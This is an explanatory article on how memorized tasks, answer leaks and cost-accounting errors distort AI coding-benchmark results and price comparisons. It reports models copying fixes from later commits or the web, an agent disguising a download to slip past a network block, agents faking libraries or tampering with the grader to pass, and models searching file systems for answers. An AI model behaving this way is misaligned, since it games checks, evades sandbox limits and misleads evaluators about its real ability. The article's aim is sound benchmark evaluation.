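OpenAI became suspicious about SWE-bench Verified when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that it had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included a note that this parameter might have been added around version 4.1 or 4.2 of the web framework Django. So memorized details can help a model pass a faulty test that would reject other correct solutions.

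OpenAI then built an automated probe. For each task, the probe gave GPT-5 the task's ID, the description, the developers' fix and the tests. GPT-5 had 15 turns to get details of the task from another model, and it could change its approach after each reply. One judge model rated how much new, task-specific information the replies contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much to the other model, and staff reviewed the examples OpenAI published.

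The targets were GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview:

- GPT-5.2 got a task ID and part of a sentence about avoiding a database query when the username is missing. It named the right file and method and gave the exact new condition, which also covers a missing password.
- Claude Opus 4.5 got a task ID and a short description of a change to the astronomy library Astropy. It named the file and method, and quoted both the removed code and the comment above it word for word.
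- Gemini 3 Flash got only a task ID. It described the bug, a username check that allows a trailing line break, and gave the exact corrected patterns.

The Gemini example is the most convincing, because nobody could work out a fix from an ID number. A good programmer could have guessed most of GPT-5.2's answer from the hint, but probably not the part about the password.

OpenAI published examples but no overall rates, so readers can't use the probe to work out how many points memorization added to any model's score. The same probe found fewer and milder cases on SWE-Bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

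*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports leakage rates from a manual probe. The researchers gave four models a task ID and a few pieces of the issue description, then gradually revealed more of it. After each round, experts checked whether the reply contained correct details that weren't in the prompt. They found clear signs of leakage on more than 65% of the Verified tasks for every model. On more than 18%, the model could recall parts of the actual fix or tests.

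The 18% is more useful than the higher figure, which also counts replies that name the right file or function. A model could often name these from other training data about the project, without having been trained on the task itself.

### Old tasks against new ones

Comparing old and new tasks from the same project can separate a model's memory of a task from its knowledge of the project. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) gave ten models an issue description and the project's name, without its code or file list, and asked them to name a file that the real fix changed.

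OpenAI's o3 did best, scoring 76% on SWE-bench Verified and 70% on the tasks whose descriptions don't give clues by mentioning file paths or imports. It scored 63% on similarly filtered tasks from the rest of SWE-bench, 50% on newer issues from the same projects, and 47% on issues from seven other popular Python projects.

The 20-point gap between Verified and the newer issues suggests that o3's training data included some of the Verified tasks as well as the projects they came from. But engineers selected the Verified tasks partly for their clear descriptions, which make the right file easier to guess. This could account for some of the gap.

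Liang and colleagues also looked for copied text. They deleted the functions that each fix had changed and asked models to rewrite them from the issue, the function names and the rest of the file. They then measured what share of the five-token sequences in the model's version also occurred in the developers' version. Claude 4 Opus had the highest overlap, 34.9% on Verified, but only 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects and 13.9% on the other projects.

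Some overlap is normal because two programmers who solve the same problem will often write similar lines. The researchers therefore also compared each answer with the original buggy function. General familiarity with the project would not explain answers that are closer to the fix than to the buggy code. On Verified, the Claude models' answers were closer to the fix, while on the newer issues most models' answers were closer to the buggy code.

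In a third test, the models saw only the code just before the lines that the fix changed, and had to continue it. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed section exactly in 31.6% of the Verified tasks, compared with 12.1% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This is some evidence that more capable models memorize more. But a task counted even if only one section matched, and a section can be very short. The researchers gave no figures from newer tasks for this test, so it isn't clear how many matches would occur by chance.

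Similar problems affect questions about code. *Beyond Code Snippets* (2026) tested models on questions from the help site Stack Overflow about software projects. Some of the models' answers were almost word-for-word copies of the accepted ones. Accuracy also fell substantially when the prompt asked models to ignore prior knowledge, although that instruction could lower accuracy for other reasons.

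### Fresh repository tasks

Benchmarks can also avoid old tasks. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated system that turns newly resolved GitHub issues into tasks like those in SWE-bench. The public leaderboard runs every model five times in the same simple scaffold and marks any result that includes issues from before the model's release.

The researchers compared scores on SWE-bench Verified with scores on issues from March and April 2025. DeepSeek-V3's December 2024 version scored 35.2% on SWE-bench Verified and 21.9% on the 2025 issues, and its March 2025 version scored 39.7% and 21.3%. Qwen2.5-72B's score dropped much less, from 11.3% to 9.3%.

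These drops alone don't prove contamination, because an automated system lets through more vague or unsolvable tasks than human reviewers do, which lowers every score. A change in the gap between two models is more informative. The newer DeepSeek version led the older one by 4.5 points on Verified but trailed it by 0.6 points on the fresh tasks, so its apparent progress didn't carry over to new issues. However, the fresh set had only about 100 tasks, so the difference could be partly luck.

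A reader can check a claimed tie the same way. If a cheap setup matches a frontier model on an old benchmark but falls well behind on a fresh one, contamination is a likely explanation, but the fresh tasks may instead be harder and the old ones too easy to separate the two. Comparing both on fresh tasks about as hard as the old ones would help show which explanation is right.

Another protection is to use private tasks, like the company codebases in SWE-Bench Pro, which were never on the public web. But outsiders can't inspect them for faults, and once a tester sends them to a provider's servers, they stay private only if the provider doesn't train on them.

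### Rewriting a familiar project

Fresh tasks are scarce, so Chen and colleagues tried to make old ones unfamiliar. They reworded the issue description, renamed the project's files, classes and functions (the class QuerySet might become LedgerSuite), reordered the functions within files, and rewrote the code near the bug without fixing it. The program still worked the same way, and they used the same hidden tests for scoring.

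| Model | Original tasks, % | New names only, % | All four changes, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8 | 66.8 | 66.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 40.4 | 35.6 |
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6 | 37.2 | 36.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7 | not run | 42.3 |

The first three models ran on all 500 Verified tasks. Gemini ran only on the 300 with the strongest signs of leakage, so its larger drop isn't comparable with theirs.

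Rewording the issue had almost no effect, while using new names had the largest. The models also had to search more. DeepSeek-v4-Flash averaged 100 steps per task instead of 46 and used about 3.5 times as many input tokens. A contaminated benchmark can therefore make a model look both better and cheaper to run.

Two models also switched order. GPT-5.4-mini, the smaller of OpenAI's two models here, led GPT 5.1 by 2.2 points on the original tasks and trailed it by 0.6 points after the changes. Both gaps could be noise, but they are about the size of the leads reported for many cheap setups.

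A model that hadn't seen the answers could still score lower on renamed code, because any programmer can infer something about what a class does from the name "QuerySet", while "LedgerSuite" is misleading. To check for this, the researchers applied all four changes to 110 SWE-rebench tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 17.3% of them before the changes and 17.3% after, which suggests that the changes don't make unfamiliar tasks harder.

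I would not rely too heavily on this control. On Verified, GPT-5.4-mini lost about a quarter of its solved tasks. The same proportional loss from 17.3% would be about four points, or four or five tasks out of 110, which a test this small could easily miss. The drops on Verified probably reflect a mixture of memorized tasks, familiarity with famous projects and less helpful names.

### When a test finds nothing

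A preprint may report that tests for contamination found none. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each of these tests can miss a contaminated model.

Searching the training data for matching text misses paraphrases and translations, and few outsiders can do it because most developers don't release that data. Asking the model to complete a benchmark problem doesn't require the data, but Yang and colleagues point out that a model trained on altered versions won't complete the original text. OpenAI's probe needed up to 15 attempts by a strong model that already knew the answer, so a few simple prompts would probably find much less.

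A small comparison also needs a very sensitive probe for memorization. Suppose a probe detects 30% of the problems a model has memorized, and three memorized problems account for a cheap setup's lead. The probe has a 34% chance (0.7³) of missing all three. Even if it finds one, the reader must still work out whether the model could have solved that problem without having seen it.

The date test is more reliable because it doesn't depend on getting a model to output what it has memorized, but it works only if the developer gives an accurate cutoff date that covers all the training data. Some developers publish two dates, one up to which the model's knowledge is reliable and a later one when the training data ends. The date test needs the later one. The safest choice is to use only problems published after both models were released.

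For GVS5H, this would mean collecting hard contest problems published after the newest model came out and running both setups on them. Getting 100 such problems might take several months of contests. The tester would also need good hidden tests. Contest sites don't publish all of theirs, so Jain and colleagues had to generate some with a language model. The model runs would be fairly cheap. At the preprint's prices, one pass over 100 problems costs about $61 for Fable 5 and $6 for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with GVS5H.

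## Whether the answer could be found during the run

A model that never saw a benchmark in training can still copy the solutions if it can access them during the run, which is called an answer leak. A leak inflates the score as contamination does, but it leaves better evidence because the trajectory records the file the model opened, the command it ran or the web page it loaded to get the answer. A tester can also prevent leaks by changing the test environment, but that doesn't stop a model from reproducing a fix it memorized.

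Using new tasks doesn't solve the problem. If developers fixed a bug last week, the fix is too recent for any model's training data, but it may already be online. There are four main channels:

- Later project history: a repository keeps every saved change, called a commit, and the model's copy may include commits from after the bug report, one of which is the fix.
- The web: the tasks come from public projects, so their fixes are public too.
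- The task text: the instructions may give away the solution instead of just describing the problem.
- A shared workspace: if the grader runs in the environment that the model has been changing, those changes can affect the verdict. The model then gets credit without having the answer at all.

### IQuest-Coder-V1

On 1 January 2026, IQuestLab, the AI research division of the Beijing hedge fund Ubiquant, released a family of open coding models called IQuest-Coder-V1. The largest has 40 billion parameters and an announced score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified. The developers' *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 76.3% for GPT-5.1. A model that people could run on their own hardware therefore seemed to beat all the leading commercial ones.

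IQuestLab had published its trajectories, and outside readers who went through them found that the test environments still contained later commits, where the model had looked up the fixes. On Hacker News, one reader asked how a model of that size could do so well, and another suspected that the developers had trained it on test data. One commenter thought the leak was probably an honest oversight by people new to benchmarking. Another agreed, but said the researchers would have caught it immediately if they had looked at the outputs.

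IQuestLab corrected the score to 76.2%. Its Hugging Face page for the model, *IQuest-Coder-V1-40B-Loop-Instruct*, gives the new score and links to a notice titled "Clarification: Regarding the Performance of IQuest-Coder-V1". According to AiCybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1* (2026), the first evaluation used outdated Docker images (saved copies of each task's software environment), and IQuestLab then reran it in the official SWE-bench environment. IQuestLab's GitHub page, *IQuest-Coder-V1*, provides the evaluation code and a full set of trajectories.

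The correction removed 26 of the model's 407 solved tasks and moved it from first place in the comparison to slightly below GPT-5.1. The drop doesn't show exactly how much the leak added, because scores vary somewhat between runs anyway. If the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, the value Bjarnason and colleagues used, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 2.1. A drop of 5.2 points is then unlikely to be luck alone, but the leak's real effect could be from about one point to nine.

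The corrected score is still very good for a 40-billion-parameter model. IQuestLab also deserves some credit for the discovery, since the problem would probably have gone unnoticed if it had published only the 81.4% score.

### A fault that SWE-bench had already fixed

The maintainers of SWE-bench had known about this fault for months. In 2025 the user jacobkahn reported it on the benchmark's GitHub page as issue 465, "Repo state loopholes during agentic evaluation". Members of the SWE-bench team later said on Hacker News that their existing code to hide later commits didn't hide all of them. They had read many trajectories without noticing the problem, and thought that only recent models had started to use the loophole.

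A team member wrote that the fault had affected very few agents, and only a small share of their runs. A reader objected that this estimate rested on a quick preliminary search, and that the team had said it had no automatic way to check existing trajectories. The team may well have been right about the models of the time, but the estimate can't be extended to newer models, and an old leaderboard entry could still be affected even if nobody has found a problem in it.

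The team fixed the images, but testers have to download the new ones to get the fix. IQuestLab and Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, both ran into the fault after the repair, using stored images that predated it. Dan and colleagues note that users reported similar leaks in SWE-Bench Pro in 2025 and again in 2026. Readers can't tell whether the environment had the fault if the only detail in a preprint is "we used SWE-bench Verified".

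### How many points a leak can add

On SWE-Bench Pro, the effects have been much larger than five points. While repairing the benchmark, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied the published solution word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of those tasks but failed the other 114. Losing 114 of the benchmark's 731 tasks lowers a score by almost 16 points.

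SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate repair, found an even larger effect. After its developers blocked the leaks, 186 of one model's passes became failures, while 15 failures became passes. Luck alone would have caused about as many changes in each direction, so a rough estimate is that 15 of the 186 were due to chance and the other 171 to the leaks. If the model ran on all 731 tasks, the leaks added roughly 23 percentage points to its score.

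The most detailed figures come from Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, published by Cursor, in which an AI auditor read 731 trajectories of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro at maximum effort. The auditor saw the problem and the full trajectory, but not whether the run had passed. It judged that in 63% of the successful runs the model had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. Across all the trajectories, the model had found the fix on the web in 57% and in the project's later history in 9%.

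Cursor then removed the project history, restricted internet access and ran the benchmark again. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

These numbers also show that a model may copy a fix it could have written itself. If all the retrieved fixes counted as failures, Opus 4.8 would score only about 32%, far below the 73.0% it scored in the stricter test. It had retrieved roughly 400 fixes but solved only about 103 fewer tasks in the stricter test, so it could apparently solve around three-quarters of the copied tasks by itself. The equivalent figure for the model that copied 351 solutions is 68%. A weaker model could probably solve a smaller share of the tasks it copied.

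Restricting access can also block legitimate help, such as a library's documentation, and scores vary randomly between runs. The drop in score is therefore only an estimate of what the leak contributed.

### When a leak creates a tie

A leak matters most for a claimed match when one side uses it more than the other. Cursor's tests on SWE-bench Multilingual, which includes several programming languages, have some clear examples:

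| Setup | Standard test, % | Restricted test, % | Drop, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, maximum effort | 91.2 | 82.0 | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2 | 71.6 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high effort | 79.0 | 75.2 | 3.8 |
| Opus 4.6, maximum effort | 76.3 | 76.1 | 0.3 |

In the standard test, Composer 2.5 tied with GPT-5.4 and led Opus 4.6 by almost three points. In the restricted test, it trailed GPT-5.4 by 3.6 points and Opus 4.6 by 4.5. It ranked ninth of the 18 setups in the full comparison but dropped to last in the restricted test.

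Jain gives no confidence intervals, so gaps of three or four points may be partly noise. Cursor also has a stake in the result, since it promotes its own benchmark built from private code. But the result is more believable because Cursor's own model, Composer, did so badly, and Jain writes that the company doesn't consider Composer's standard SWE-Bench Pro score reliable.

The size of the leak also depends on seemingly unrelated settings, such as effort level and prompt wording. On the Multilingual tasks, Opus 4.8 lost 3.8 to 5.2 points at low, medium and high effort, but 8.2 and 9.1 at the two highest settings. Attempts to find the answer also became more common when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping. Many scaffolds give this kind of instruction, so a scaffold could raise a score partly by making the model search harder for a published fix.

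Leak rates don't carry over from one setup to another. When Dan and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 on their repaired tasks with the network open, 32 of 642 runs (5%) contacted sites that host code, and 25 downloaded the task's own repository. That is far below the 57% in Cursor's audit, although Opus 5 is the newer model.

### Whether looking up the fix is cheating

Several commenters on Hacker News argued that a model that finds an existing fix is doing what a sensible programmer would do, since it wastes time to repair a bug that a colleague has already repaired on another branch. Jain accepts a version of this argument, and writes that broad access may be part of the task when a test measures how well an agent uses the surroundings of a real codebase.

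The score then measures something a buyer can't use. As another commenter pointed out, real projects don't contain future commits. Most of a buyer's open bugs have no published fix, so a model that solved 15% of a benchmark by looking up answers won't be able to do that at work. Searching the web for documentation and reading a file's earlier history are useful in real work, so a good test should block access to the answer and leave everything else available.

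*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested whether models look for answers even when there are none to find. It used unseen problems in an environment that could not leak the solution. Nearly every model tried to recover the solution anyway. Some searched the project's history, and others went on to search the rest of the file system. The attempts clustered on the hardest problems, and models differed in how often they tried and how far they went.

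Gui's summary doesn't give the number of models or problems, so "nearly every" can't be turned into a rate. The attempts also couldn't raise any scores, because there was nothing to find. But if the pattern is general, leaks would distort results most on hard tasks, which separate a frontier model from a cheap one. Gui thinks models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked answers. That is plausible, but observing models after training can't establish how they learned it.

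### Closing the channels

Testers remove the project's later history in different ways. In its runs of SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI deletes all history after the date of the original issue, which leaves the model the earlier commits that a programmer would normally have. Cursor deletes the whole history, gives the model a project with a single commit, and restores the original history only for grading. Cursor's method is safer, but it removes information that can help with some bugs.

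Network restrictions also vary in strictness. SWE-Bench Pro Verified blocks a list of code-hosting sites. Such a list has to be complete to work, and one agent in Cursor's audit found a copy of SWE-bench on another site, with the hidden tests and the reference fix. Cursor's restricted test allows access only to approved sites for downloading software packages. Even those may hold a later release of the project with the bug fixed, and Jain calls the control "best-effort".

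Dan and colleagues call the strictest version the locked protocol. While the model is working, its environment can connect only to the model's own address. They also switch off the scaffold's remote web tools, because a search run on a provider's servers would bypass the restriction. In one run, Gemini disguised a download request as traffic to the permitted address, and the network blocked it.

With the network closed, some agents that couldn't download a software library made a fake one. The original grader ran in the same environment as the agent and accepted the fake. Gemini faked a library on three tasks, and Opus 5 and Inkling did so too. Dan and colleagues also wrote a test script that changed none of the project's source code and still got full marks by tampering with a program the grader relied on.

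To prevent this, they save the model's changes to the project, apply them to a fresh copy of the environment and run the hidden tests there, so anything the model altered outside the project has no effect. All of the fake libraries passed in the original environment and failed in the clean one. However, in their comparison of three scaffolds, Dan and colleagues graded each run in the environment the agent had used, so a few of those passes could be false even though the network was locked.

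A clean copy can't expose a fake that is part of the submitted changes. To find such fakes, Dan and colleagues search the submissions for signs such as large new folders that imitate an outside library, and the trajectories for successful downloads. Cursor's AI auditor does a broader check and can review hundreds of long trajectories that nobody would read in full. Jain doesn't report how often its judgments agree with a person's, so the 63% may be somewhat off.

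None of these measures helps when the task text gives away the solution, because the model is supposed to read the instructions. One SWE-Bench Pro task specified which block of code to change, and around which function call. The repaired version describes only how the program should behave when decryption fails. People can disagree about when a precise instruction becomes a leak. Engineers rejected the AI audits' complaints on 45 tasks, 26 of which involved a claimed solution leak.

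The text the model receives also matters. The comments on a GitHub issue often include the fix, but a Hacker News user criticised an audit for counting them as leaks when SWE-bench's creators had stated that the benchmark doesn't use them. Instructions that leak the answer usually threaten a comparison less than open network access does, because both models read the same instructions.

### Why GVS5H is mostly safe from leaks

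In GVS5H, the calls had no tools beyond the shared files. The models could not browse the web, run commands or look around the file system, and a contest problem has no project history to search. The single calls to Fable 5 had access to even less. Solutions to the 100 problems were online, but neither side could fetch them during the run, so the 2.6-point lead is very unlikely to come from a leak. Most claims about repository benchmarks lack this advantage.

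The scaffold's verifier and the grader both execute programs that the model wrote, and LiveCodeBench runs them inside the grader's own process. In theory, a program could still interfere with the grader or read files that it shouldn't see. There is no sign that this happened, and the released answers make it easy to check. A contest program only has to read its input and print a result, so a reader could search the accepted programs for any that open other files or use the network. A stronger test would be to rerun the accepted programs in a separate process, with the expected outputs stored elsewhere.

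### Checking a repository benchmark

The first thing to check in a claim about repository repairs is the environment version, which is separate from the benchmark and scaffold versions. The version number on SWE-bench's own model comparison, for example, refers to the scaffold. According to Jain, SWE-bench removed later commits from its images in 2025 and did more cleanup in early 2026, so a preprint should give the date or identifier of the images it used. If the preprint takes a rival's score from a leaderboard, readers need the same information about that run.

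The preprint should also state its network policy in enough detail to show what the model could reach. "No internet access" is ambiguous if the scaffold has a search tool that runs outside the test environment.

Published trajectories let readers check whether these rules worked. Even when a provider hides the model's reasoning, the trajectories still show the commands it ran and the pages it retrieved. A reader without time to read 500 of them can start with the tasks that only the cheap setup solved, since its lead or tie depends on them.

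If only the final code is available, a cruder check is the script described in SWE-bench (2025), which removes comments and similar clutter from each submission and looks for the reference fix word for word. A high share of exact matches is suspicious. A single match means little when the fix is short, and about a third of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified need only one or two changed lines. The script also can't distinguish a leaked fix from a memorized one, and it misses copied fixes that the model has reworded.

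The authors should also report a second score that counts suspect runs as failures. This score is usually too harsh, as the 32% for Opus 4.8 shows, but it's a useful stress test. Suppose a cheap setup and a frontier model each solve 400 of 500 tasks, and a review finds 20 suspect passes for the cheap setup and 10 for the frontier model. The least favourable count for the cheap setup removes its 20 suspect passes and keeps the frontier model's 10, giving 76% against 80%. If a buyer would accept a four-point deficit, the leak doesn't threaten the claim.

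If a buyer wouldn't accept scores from a run where the answers could be found, both setups need to be rerun on all 500 tasks without access to the answers. Rerunning only the 20 suspect tasks would cost less, but the cheap setup already passed those tasks, so its score could only fall, and a failure by chance would look like evidence of copying.

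## What the reported cost must include

A setup's cost is the price of every model call it makes, plus any tools and computing it pays for. Suppose a call has x tokens of new input, h tokens of cached input and y tokens of output, each with its own rate. The total is

C = Σ (x · r_in + h · r_cache + y · r_out) + T + H

where the sum runs over all calls, T is the charge for paid tools such as web search, and H is the cost of computers that the tester owns or rents. Cached input is text that the provider processed in an earlier call and can reuse, usually at a large discount. Output includes reasoning, even if the provider shows only a summary of it. A tester who counts the tokens in the saved text, instead of using the provider's own counts, will get too low a bill.

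H, the cost of the computing used to run code, is close to zero for contest problems but can be most of the total cost for other work. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, had agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. Computing for the agents' experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs.

### Calls that go missing

These are the easiest calls to leave out:

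- planning and brainstorming before the first program
- candidate programs that the setup rejected
- judges, which are calls that score or compare candidates
- summaries of earlier work, such as the one GVS5H requests when a worker hits the output cap
- retries after an error or a dropped connection
- everything spent on problems that the setup failed to solve

Calls that run too long are especially expensive. With GVS5H, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next made 3,141 calls over the five passes, and 92 of them hit the cap of 128,000 output tokens. Those 92 were 3% of the calls but produced about a fifth of the output. Each cost six cents, slightly more than the average for a whole managed run. Excluding such calls as errors would have lowered the cheap setup's reported cost by about a fifth and Fable 5's, which had only three, by about 6%. Gao and colleagues counted them, along with retried and discarded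 attempts, because a provider would have charged for all of them.

Failed runs also tend to cost more than successful ones. In the scaffold comparison by Dan and colleagues, the median failed run wrote 1.6 to 2.0 times as many tokens as the median solved run with the same model and scaffold, because the failing agents mostly kept running instead of stopping early. A reported cost that covers only the solved problems therefore leaves out the runs that tend to be more expensive.

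Some scaffolds start helper agents whose calls don't appear in the main log. Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues avoided this problem in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) by sending almost all requests through one server of their own, which recorded the tokens in each. A preprint that takes its token counts from the scaffold's summary should specify whether they include the helper agents' tokens.

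### Cost per attempt and per solved problem

The cost per attempt is the cost of one complete run at one problem. The cost per problem can be several times that if the setup makes several attempts before it submits an answer. The cost per solved problem is the total cost, including failures, divided by the number of problems solved. If each problem gets one attempt at cost c and the setup solves a share p of them, the cost per solved problem is c / p.

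The ranking can depend on which one a preprint reports. DeepSWE is a benchmark of 113 long software tasks that its makers at the company Datacurve wrote from scratch. Datacurve's *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) gives the pass rates and costs per attempt below, and the last column divides one by the other:

| Model and effort | Tasks solved, % | Cost per attempt | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, max | 70 | $21.63 | $30.90 |
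| GPT-5.5, extra high | 67 | $7.23 | $10.79 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 52 | $5.65 | $10.87 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 31 | $2.82 | $9.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 30 | $5.52 | $18.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 12 | $9.48 | $79.00 |

Sonnet 4.6 is cheaper than GPT-5.5 per attempt, but costs 70% more per solved task.

Kimi K2.7 Code has the lowest cost per solved task, but it fails more than two-thirds of the time. The benchmark's grader finds those failures for free, while a buyer has to find them some other way. If each attempt costs c to run and V to check, and a fraction p of attempts succeed, the cost per solved task is (c + V) / p. GPT-5.5 becomes cheaper than Kimi once V is above about $0.98, which pays for about 24 seconds of skilled programming time at METR's valuation of $150 an hour. A weak model's low cost per solved task can therefore be very misleading for work that a person has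 to review.

### Recomputing the GVS5H bill

Gao and colleagues published the token counts and rates, so a reader can redo the arithmetic. One pass of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with GVS5H used 1.293 million input tokens and 11.838 million output tokens over the 100 problems:

1.293 × $0.15 + 11.838 × $0.47 = $0.194 + $5.564 = $5.76

For a pass of single calls to Fable 5, the numbers are

0.0899 × $10 + 1.2043 × $50 = $0.899 + $60.215 = $61.11

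The first is 9.4% of the second, which agrees with the 9% in the abstract. The other bills are in the table below. Its last column divides the extra cost of the scaffold by the number of extra problems it solved:

| Model | Single call, per pass | With GVS5H, per pass | Single call, per solved problem | With GVS5H, per solved problem | Extra cost per extra problem solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
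| GPT-5.6-Luna | $0.41 | $1.50 | $0.006 | $0.018 | $0.10 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | $2.73 | $5.76 | $0.032 | $0.062 | $0.34 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | $3.41 | $11.71 | $0.042 | $0.13 | $1.15 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | $3.46 | $15.43 | $0.039 | $0.17 | $3.33 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | $18.95 | $47.82 | $0.28 | $0.52 | $1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $61.11 | not run | $0.68 | not run | – |

The scaffold roughly doubles Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's cost per solved problem, from 3.2 to 6.2 cents, but it also solves about nine of the 16 problems the plain model leaves unsolved, at 34 cents each. A single call to Fable 5 would solve about six more problems than a single call to Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, at $9.42 for each additional problem. By the same formula as before, the scaffold is worth its price if checking a program costs more than about 26 cents.

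Much of the saving comes from the cheap models themselves. A single call to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with no scaffold, solved 88.4% of the problems for $3.46, two points below Fable 5 at 6% of the price. Adding GVS5H and switching to Qwen3.8-Flash-Next raises the score by 4.6 points for another $2.30. A headline that credits the scaffold with the whole tenfold saving would be wrong, as the preprint's own tables clearly show.

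Most doubts about prices don't apply to the comparison between OpenAI's two models, because both rates come from OpenAI's official price list. GPT-5.6-Luna with GVS5H scored 81.2% for $1.50 a pass, and a single call to GPT-5.6-Terra scored 80.8% for $3.41.

### Whether the prices are right

The $5.76 is a calculated cost that nobody actually paid. Gao and colleagues ran both Qwen3.8 models on their own hardware and priced the tokens at rates from OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many hosting companies. This is reasonable, because a buyer without suitable hardware would have to rent the model. But hosts charge different rates for the same open model, so the calculated cost depends on which rate the tester picks.

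At the assumed rate, Qwen3.8-27B's pass with GVS5H costs $47.82, or 78% of Fable 5's. At 1.28 times that rate, it would cost $61.21 and the advantage would be gone. Gao and colleagues report this and note that the higher rate is within the range that hosts charge. Their p-value of 0.0006 for the cost difference only means that the gap is stable from one pass to the next at the assumed price. It doesn't cover uncertainty about the price, which they describe as larger than any of their p-values. The claim that Qwen3.8-27B beats Fable 5 "for a slightly lower price" is therefore weak.

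In the preprint's model card, the headline model is called Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, but the OpenRouter listing the preprint cites for the price is called "Qwen3.8 Flash". These may be two names for one model, or the listing may be for a related model with its own price. The preprint doesn't explain the difference, so a reader should ask which model the price applies to.

The answer is unlikely to overturn the result, because the rate would have to be 10.6 times higher for the cheap setup to cost as much as Fable 5. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is a much larger model, with 16 billion parameters active for each output token, compared with 6 billion for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. At DeepSeek's rates, the Qwen pass would cost $14.59, which is 24% of Fable 5's bill rather than "9%", but still "a fraction of the price".

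The preprint also leaves out discounts for caching and for batches, which are large groups of requests that a provider can process when it has spare capacity. Caching would barely change the headline cost ratio even if it made input free, because input is only 3% of the bill for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with GVS5H and 1.5% for Fable 5. Caching matters more for GPT-5.6-Terra with GVS5H, where input is 19% of the bill.

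A batch discount would mostly help Fable 5. Its calls don't depend on each other, so a tester can submit all 100 in one batch. Each round of GVS5H needs the previous round's result, so running every round as a batch could take days. With half off for Fable 5 and no discount for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the cost ratio rises from 9% to 19%. If the Qwen model also cost as much as DeepSeek's, the ratio would be 48%, so the cheap setup would still cost less than half as much.

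### Cached tokens and the DeepSWE dispute

Caching hardly matters for GVS5H because it makes few calls and its files are short. It matters much more for coding agents that work in a repository, because they usually resend the whole conversation with each step. If every step adds 5,500 tokens, an agent that takes 100 steps reads or writes 550,000 new tokens but resends about 27 million old ones.

Alderson's *Watch out for cache read costs* calculates the bill for a Claude Opus 5 session at two lengths. Cached input accounts for 45% of the $2.32 bill when the session is short, and 76% of the $21.34 bill when the same session continues to 100 steps. If the cached rate is a tenth of the normal rate and a tester mistakenly charges the normal rate for cached input, the longer session appears to cost about $168, almost eight times the correct amount.

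A public complaint about the DeepSWE leaderboard alleged a mistake of this kind. The leaderboard listed DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, at $4.22 per task. According to the complaint, the correct figure was about $0.86, and the leaderboard had inflated it by pricing cached tokens at the full rate. The complaint's author later retracted other findings in it, so this one also calls for caution.

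The size of the alleged error is plausible. With a 90% discount on cached input, the corrected bill would be $0.86 if cached tokens accounted for about 88% of the original bill. Alier Forment and colleagues ran seven scaffolds and found that the median share of input that came from the cache ranged from 77% to 98%, depending on the scaffold. When they applied the same discount to their own results, the typical bill fell by about two-thirds.

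The maintainers' post on the June revision doesn't settle the dispute. In it, Datacurve describes changes to the grading and the test environments, but the revised table covers eight models and leaves out DeepSeek V4 Pro. Together AI, a company that sells access to open models, later reported an average of $0.24 per task for a newer build of V4 Pro, released in August. This makes $0.86 look more realistic than $4.22 but doesn't confirm it, because the build is different, its price may be different too, and the company has an interest in making open models look cheap.

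The error, if it was one, made a cheap model look almost five times as expensive as it was. Readers who check only for omitted costs would miss this kind of mistake.

Charging the full rate is sometimes correct, though, because some hosts offer no caching. SWE-rebench counted cached tokens as ordinary input for Qwen3-Coder-Next, a small open model, because many hosts didn't support caching for it. That put its average cost per problem close to that of GLM-5, a much larger model. For another open model, MiniMax M2, SWE-rebench moved its runs from OpenRouter to the developer's own service to get caching, and added a column for the share of cached tokens. A reader can use this column to reprice the run for a host with or without caching.

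Other leaderboards handle caching differently. The costs on Princeton's HAL leaderboard for *SWE-bench Verified Mini* ignore the savings from caching in the SWE-Agent scaffold, according to its page. In its own runs of SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI limits each model to 2 million uncached tokens and, separately, 20 million cached tokens. Comparing a frontier model's cost from one leaderboard with a cheap model's cost from another can therefore show a gap that comes only from how each leaderboard accounts for caching.

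Prices also go out of date. The *DeepSWE Benchmark Report*, an unofficial analysis of the leaderboard's data, recalculated MiMo V2.5 Pro's costs after the model's developer permanently cut its price. The cost per attempt dropped from $1.99 to $0.13, and the cost per solved task from $10.20 to $0.69, although the model's answers had not changed. A preprint should therefore date its prices, which may change even between versions of the preprint. Gao and colleagues give the date they read each rate.

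### Electricity against API charges

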